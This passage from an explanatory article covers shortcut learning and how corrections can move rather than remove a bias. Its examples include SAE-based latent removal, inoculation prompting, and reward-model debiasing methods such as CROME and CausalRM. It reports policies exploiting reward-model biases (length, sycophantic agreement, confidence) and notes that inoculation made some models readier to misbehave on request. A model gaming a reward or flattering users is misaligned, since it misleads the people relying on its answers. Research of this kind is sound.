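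The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The "sex" column gives the share of answers that matched the person's sex, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so a classifier that ignored sex would score about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Sex | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
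| The same, trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents removed using labels for sex | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 single units removed using labels for sex | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With further training, the edited classifier came within three points of one trained on balanced data, although each profession had appeared with only one sex in the labelled examples. The comparison with single units suggests that the SAE was essential. The researchers also tried to judge single units by eye, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

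This case was favourable because anyone can see that "she" has nothing to do with nursing. A pathologist looking at tissue images may be unable to tell whether a latent reflects a BRAF mutation or microsatellite instability. If the SAE has merged nursing and women in one latent, keeping it preserves the shortcut, but removing it loses part of the core feature. A person also has to read every latent, which is manageable for 67 but would take much longer for a large model with thousands of relevant ones.

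### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent a grouping rather than remove it afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, October 2025) describes its use in fine-tuning language models on flawed examples. The developer adds an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, leaves the example answers unchanged, and omits the instruction when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it by default.

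In one of their experiments, Llama 3 8B Instruct rated restaurant reviews from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). Each prompt contained a review and a list of the topics it mentioned, such as food or ambiance. The researchers selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance were always rated 3 or 4, and all others 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this correlation in the test data, so a model that had learned to rely on ambiance would do badly.

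During training, the inoculation prompts stated that reviews in the ambiance category had higher ratings. When tested with an ordinary prompt, models trained this way were much more accurate on the reversed data than models trained without the instruction. The best of six prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation, and even the worst did substantially better than only adding a corrective instruction at test time. These results were averages over at least ten training runs. The method also worked in a version of the experiment that used food as the spurious feature and left out the topic lists.

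Prompts that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt. Vague descriptions of the correlation helped less than specific ones. The treated model also learned to use the shortcut on request, relying more on ambiance than an untreated one when the researchers asked it to at test time.

Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of why the method works. Let *T*₀ be how strongly the untrained model shows a trait, *T*ₛ how strongly it shows the trait when the prompt asks for it, and *T** how strongly the training answers show it. After training with the prompt, the predicted strength without the prompt is

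*T*₀ + *k*(*T** − *T*ₛ),

where *k* is the share of the change that carries over once the prompt is gone. Suppose *k* = 1, the trait starts at 10 on a scale of 100, and the training answers show it at 80. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the trait to 80. If the inoculation prompt already brings it to 70, there are only 10 points left to learn, and the trait ends at 20.

Prompts that strongly produce the unwanted behaviour before training tend to protect the model better, which suggests choosing prompts on this basis. The correlation was 0.90 in the ambiance experiment, but only 0.57 in an experiment on agreeing with users about mathematics. In the mathematics experiment, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" as if it was, although most people would read the two instructions as the same.

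The same model predicts that a prompt asking for one trait can also block a correlated trait. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief, with a prompt asking for brevity. It learned nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. But when the answers were empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playfulness blocked both traits. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the prompt had already raised empathy and left less of it to learn.

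To use inoculation, developers have to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, and early tests suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation also made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request. Wichers and colleagues report that Tan and colleagues used the same idea against broader unwanted traits, including the general misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code.

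### Losing useful information

A spurious feature often predicts the right answer in most cases, so a model that ignores it will make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. On Waterbirds, group DRO lowered average accuracy, weighted to match the training mix, from 97.0% to 93.5%, and last-layer retraining lowered it from 98.1% to 94.2%. Whether the lower average accuracy is acceptable depends on how common conflict cases will be in deployment and how much harm each error does.

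Removing internal features can also damage the core feature. In the experiment on biographies, removing the 55 latents that most affected predictions of sex gave the same overall accuracy as removing those that people judged irrelevant, but worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower. Some of the latents that carried information about sex probably also helped identify one of the professions. The large improvement with further training, from 76.0% to 89.0%, suggests that removing the latents people selected also removed some useful information, which the classifier could partly replace from the latents that remained.

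### Tuning on the groups used for testing

Methods that need no group labels for training may still need them for tuning. A developer who trains twice must choose when to stop training the first model and how much extra weight to give the examples it got wrong. Liu and colleagues made these choices by measuring worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods in the field are tuned in a similar way, and argue that anyone with such labels should also use them to improve the model itself.

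Gourabathina and colleagues measured what happens without this help. They chose settings by the accuracy of the worst class instead of the worst group. The table also includes CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of certain identities correlate with the label "toxic".

| Method | Group labels for tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
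| Ordinary training | No | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| Training twice | Yes | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Training twice | No | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% |
| MARLA | Yes | 90.7% | 85.0% | 69.6% | 72.9% |
| MARLA | No | 90.1% | 82.8% | 69.7% | 71.6% |

Without group labels, training twice did worse than ordinary training on three of the four datasets. The results with labels come from earlier work and those without come from new runs, so differences in implementation may explain part of the drop in accuracy. MARLA lost at most 2.2 points without labels. It had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of the seven datasets in the comparison without group labels, although its developers ran most of the competing methods themselves.

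A benchmark that supplies labels for the tested groups therefore measures how well a method removes a shortcut that someone has already found.

### Moving reliance to another shortcut

Correcting one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. For example, if we add a second spurious feature to the small linear model from earlier, and all three features have the same value in training, gradient descent from zero gives each a weight of 1/3. If a designer then removes one spurious feature and trains the model again, the core feature and the remaining spurious feature each get a weight of 1/2.

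| Features that point the wrong way | Prediction before removal | Prediction after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Both spurious features | −1/3 | 0 |
| Only the one the designer removed | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the one that remains | 1/3 | 0 |

The correct prediction is 1, so the removal helps in the first two cases and hurts in the third. A test that breaks only the correlation the designer knows about would show an improvement.

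Gourabathina and colleagues proved a related result for group DRO. For at least one group, if the objective leaves it out, either the ordinary model is already among the best for the remaining groups, so group DRO need not improve on it, or some model that is best for the remaining groups does worse on the omitted group than the ordinary model does. The theorem doesn't imply that omitting a group always harms it. But in their tests on chest X-rays, last-layer retraining reached 75.8% in the worst group with no group information and only 63.9% when it used patients' race but not their sex. The second figure varied by about 11 points between runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

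Image classifiers can also shift from one shortcut to another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object predicted the type of car. They found that methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on the other. Developers can check for this by testing each known spurious feature separately after every correction, including those that caused no trouble before.

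## Does correcting a reward model remove a bias or move it?

When an image classifier stops relying on one shortcut, it may rely more on another. The same could happen with reward models, and developers would find it harder to notice because they usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answers, then use it to train a policy that writes new ones. Several recent methods make reward models less sensitive to features such as length, and their developers report good results. Critics argue that most of these results don't show whether the bias is gone or has moved to another feature.

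### Penalising features that someone has named

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, try to make the reward statistically independent of a chosen feature. For length, they sort answers into bins from short to long and minimise

L_pref + λ Σ MMD(P_*m*, P_*m*′).

L_pref is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, P_*m* is the distribution of rewards in bin *m*, and the sum is over pairs of bins. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are the same.

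If longer answers are better on average, equal distributions would make the reward model underrate them. A conditional version of the penalty allows for this by comparing preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected answers.

The conditional penalty did best in a test of sycophancy. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%. They then trained policies and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional one to 19.8%.

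In the film review test, models classified reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review mentioned a concept such as music. The conditional penalty reduced the measured bias for all three concepts tested, but it also lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept. Accuracy on those reviews averaged 57.6%, compared with 73.9% for the ordinary reward model and 88.0% for the unconditional penalty. With two possible answers, 57.6% is not far above guessing, which would also show no bias.

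Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat shortcuts as one class of problem and penalise several at once. Their method, PRISM, measures each suspected shortcut with a simple count or a language model's judgement. It then computes a similarity *K* for each pair of answers, which is 1 if they match on every measured shortcut and close to 0 if they differ greatly. The loss on a pair is

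−log σ(*d* − λ₁*K*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)),

and *d* is the preferred answer's lead. A further term penalises any correlation between the rewards and each shortcut.

Subtracting λ₁*K* makes training require a larger lead when the two answers are so similar in length and tone that neither feature can explain the preference. For example, if the lead is 2 and λ₁ is 1, a pair with *K* = 1 influences the weights about 2.3 times as much as a pair with *K* = 0. Ye and colleagues report that the correction consistently improved accuracy on data unlike the training data, and that policies trained with it depended less on shortcuts. However, someone still has to list the shortcuts.

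### Leaving the unwanted features unnamed

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids that list by naming the wanted features instead. In its method, CROME, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

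CROME also attaches pairs of answers to unrelated questions. For example, it attaches two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century play to a question about computer connections. Neither answer is useful, so CROME labels the pair a tie, and a reward model that favours the longer answer has a higher loss. This discourages reliance on any difference between the answers, including differences that nobody thought of. But a reward model could learn to ignore length when both answers are irrelevant and still rely on it otherwise.

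On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, CROME improved average accuracy by up to 5.3%, with gains of up to 7.1% in reasoning and 12.4% in safety.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward model's internal structure instead of its data. Its model, CausalRM, divides the activations for an answer into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A second predictor, the adversary, learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while training adjusts that part to make the adversary fail. A decoder must rebuild the original activations from both parts, which keeps the model from discarding information.

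Nothing in this procedure identifies length as non-causal. If length helps to predict preferences, the adversary can use it, so the training objective favors moving length from the non-causal part to the causal part. A penalty on the amount of information in the causal part may remove weak cues, but a strong spurious cue would improve prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

The results are better than this argument suggests. In one test, the researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the preferred one about 94% of the time. They then tested the reward models on answers where the phrase appeared at random. An ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained without the added phrases, while CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. CausalRM's average reward also hardly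 varied with the length of mathematical solutions.

### Subtracting one feature from the score

Lamparth and colleagues ask what happens to a policy when developers remove a single feature from its reward. They describe a reward model's dependence on measured features, such as length and expressed confidence, by its linear reliance:

*g* = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φ*r*].

Φ is the list of features, *r* is the reward, and E is an average over the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and answers used for testing. This is ordinary linear regression, so *g* contains the weights that best approximate the reward as a weighted sum of the features. To correct for feature *i*, the developer subtracts its contribution:

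*r*′ = *r* − *g*ᵢφᵢ.

On the audit distribution, the corrected reward model's reliance on feature *i* is now exactly zero, and its reliance on the other features is unchanged. The model is guaranteed to pass a test for length bias on those answers because the developer chose the subtraction to make it pass. The linear correction by Fein and colleagues is a similar, practical method.

A policy trained on the corrected reward writes different answers, in which the features may correlate differently. For example, suppose a starting model's answers vary in length, expressed confidence and true quality, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Longer answers hedge more (length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5) and are somewhat better (length and quality have a correlation of 0.3). Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The reward model gives weights of 0.4 to length, 0.3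 to confidence and 0.5 to quality, although people care only about quality.

If the features follow a normal distribution, optimal training shifts their averages by Σ*c*/β. Here *c* is the list of reward weights, Σ is the table of correlations and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β = 1, the averages are:

| | Policy trained on the original reward | Policy trained with length subtracted |
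|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Confidence | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Quality | +0.62 | +0.50 |

The correction removes the increase in length but triples the increase in confidence and lowers quality. The reward for length had kept confidence down, because longer answers hedge more, and had slightly raised quality.

In this example, it is slightly misleading to say that the bias has moved, because the 0.20 rise in confidence depends on how length and confidence go together in the starting model's answers, not on how much the reward model rewards confidence. If the reward model gave confidence zero weight, confidence would still rise by 0.20, from −0.20 back to the starting model's level.

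### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing the best policy for the original reward with the best policy for the corrected one:

| True quality | Other unwanted features keep their averages | Another unwanted feature's average changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
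| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

The example above is a harmful substitution. The labels are fairly strict because a change in either direction counts. A correction for length that also made a policy flatter its users less would be a contaminated success at best.

The paper then proves that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection in general. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of every test answer. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers fixed, and changes only the starting model. The same thing happens in the example if we vary the starting model's correlations:

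| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.12 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.20 | +0.12 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.20 | −0.12 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.12 | Overcorrection |

Every test of the reward model gives the same result in all four rows, because nothing that the test measures has changed.

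The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also holds only if the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting model, as in standard benchmarks. A developer who tested the reward model on the starting model's own answers could see the correlations in the table.

Some independent evidence suggests that the gap matters in practice. Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM, their own method, with InfoRM, an earlier method that filters out information irrelevant to preferences. On mathematics problems from outside the training sources, InfoRM ranked pairs of answers correctly 82.5% of the time, and an ordinary reward model did so 83.0% of the time. But policies trained with InfoRM solved only 49.9% of the problems, while those trained with the ordinary model solved 83.1%. Poor tuning of InfoRM may explain part of the difference, since Yang and colleagues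 were testing a competitor to their own method.

The subtraction can also change the overall scale of the reward. Doubling every score doesn't change the rankings or their accuracy, but it has the same effect on the policy as halving β. A corrected reward model may therefore produce a different policy partly because the reward has a stronger or weaker influence on training.

A second theorem shows that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring true quality and every unwanted feature on the list in the answers of both policies, one trained with the correction and one without. The theorem assumes that rewards and features are bounded, that no feature duplicates the others, and that each can vary while the others stay fixed. It follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by these measurements. The measurements are hard to obtain because nobody has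 an exact measure of true quality for open-ended answers, and a feature missing from the list can change unnoticed.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each answer's score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

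| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They suggest that a policy trained to write less drops its hedges, and the reward model then scores the unhedged answers as confident.

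The experiment shows clearly that a length penalty can do damage that neither measuring length nor a multiple-choice test would reveal. It is weaker evidence about removing a bias, because the researchers used fixed penalties instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length, and training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. With the strongest penalty, answers ended up 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. The penalties were also severe enough to push the policy toward short answers, instead of only removing its incentive to write long ones. With λ = 4, an answer could gain 4 points by being 100 tokens shorter, and in the Bradley-Terry formula a 4-point lead corresponds to a 98% chance of being preferred.

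The role of confidence is also uncertain. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points, while stated confidence rose by only 4. Perhaps shorter answers gave the model less room to work towards a fact, which would matter less on multiple-choice questions. Brevity would then explain both the lower accuracy and the higher confidence, and the reward for confidence might have little to do with either.

The paper's tests of published corrections are closer to what developers do. A calibration method by Huang and colleagues reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. That figure pools answers to many prompts, but a policy only chooses between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models all favoured shorter answers after calibration, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than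 it had been originally. The correction by Fein and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this critique, still improved true quality for four of the five reward models.

### How far the published tests meet the demand

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reported enough to certify a successful mitigation. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the critics' own tests. Another 12 tested trained policies and found better quality, but didn't report changes in a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of a trained policy's answers. None of the 30 measured the confidence of a trained policy's answers, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment.

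Despite these gaps in the evidence, many of the methods may work. Their developers could reply that users care about quality, so a correction that improves it succeeds even if it also changes other features. This is a good reply where quality is easy to check, as in mathematics. Policies trained with CausalRM solved 89.6% of math problems from outside the training sources, compared with 83.1% for an ordinary reward model and 88.5% for the best competing method. Because correct answers were more common, overcorrection and harmful substitution are unlikely in that setting, regardless of any change in confidence.

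The reply is weaker for conversation. Yang and colleagues used a language model to compare the policies' answers. On outside data, CausalRM's policy won 51.3% of comparisons against the ordinary policy and lost 16.1%. But if the judge is also biased towards confident answers, a shift towards confidence would look like an improvement. CausalRM's main tests for length and sycophancy don't resolve this, because they measure the reward model's scores and not the trained policy's answers.

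Srivastava and colleagues tested CROME on policies trained with DPO and in choosing the best of several answers, and report gains in both. Lamparth and colleagues recommend the second test as a substitute for full policy training that takes less compute, so CROME has already had that part of the testing they recommend. Its developers could add that CROME doesn't subtract one named feature, so Lamparth and colleagues' account of a single correction doesn't describe it exactly. It would still need testing, because a correction for many features can also affect different starting models differently. Those tests would need to measure length, confidence and agreement in the chosen answers, as well as quality and safety.

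Wang and colleagues measured sycophancy in the trained policy's answers, which is better evidence than a reward model's scores. But they studied sycophancy, length and other biases in separate experiments, so the fall from 92.7% to 19.8% doesn't show whether the less sycophantic policy also wrote longer or more confident answers.

The critics' evidence has a similar limit. The GRPO experiment used one small policy, one reward model and 600 training steps. Four seeds make chance an unlikely explanation for the result, but they don't show what would happen with another model. A policy that usually hedges with a single "probably" would shorten its answers very little by dropping it, so a length penalty might not affect its confidence. According to the paper's theorem, the same correction can succeed with one starting model and fail with another, so the paper recommends testing on at least two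 models from different families. That advice applies to the paper's length-penalty experiment as well as to the methods it criticises.
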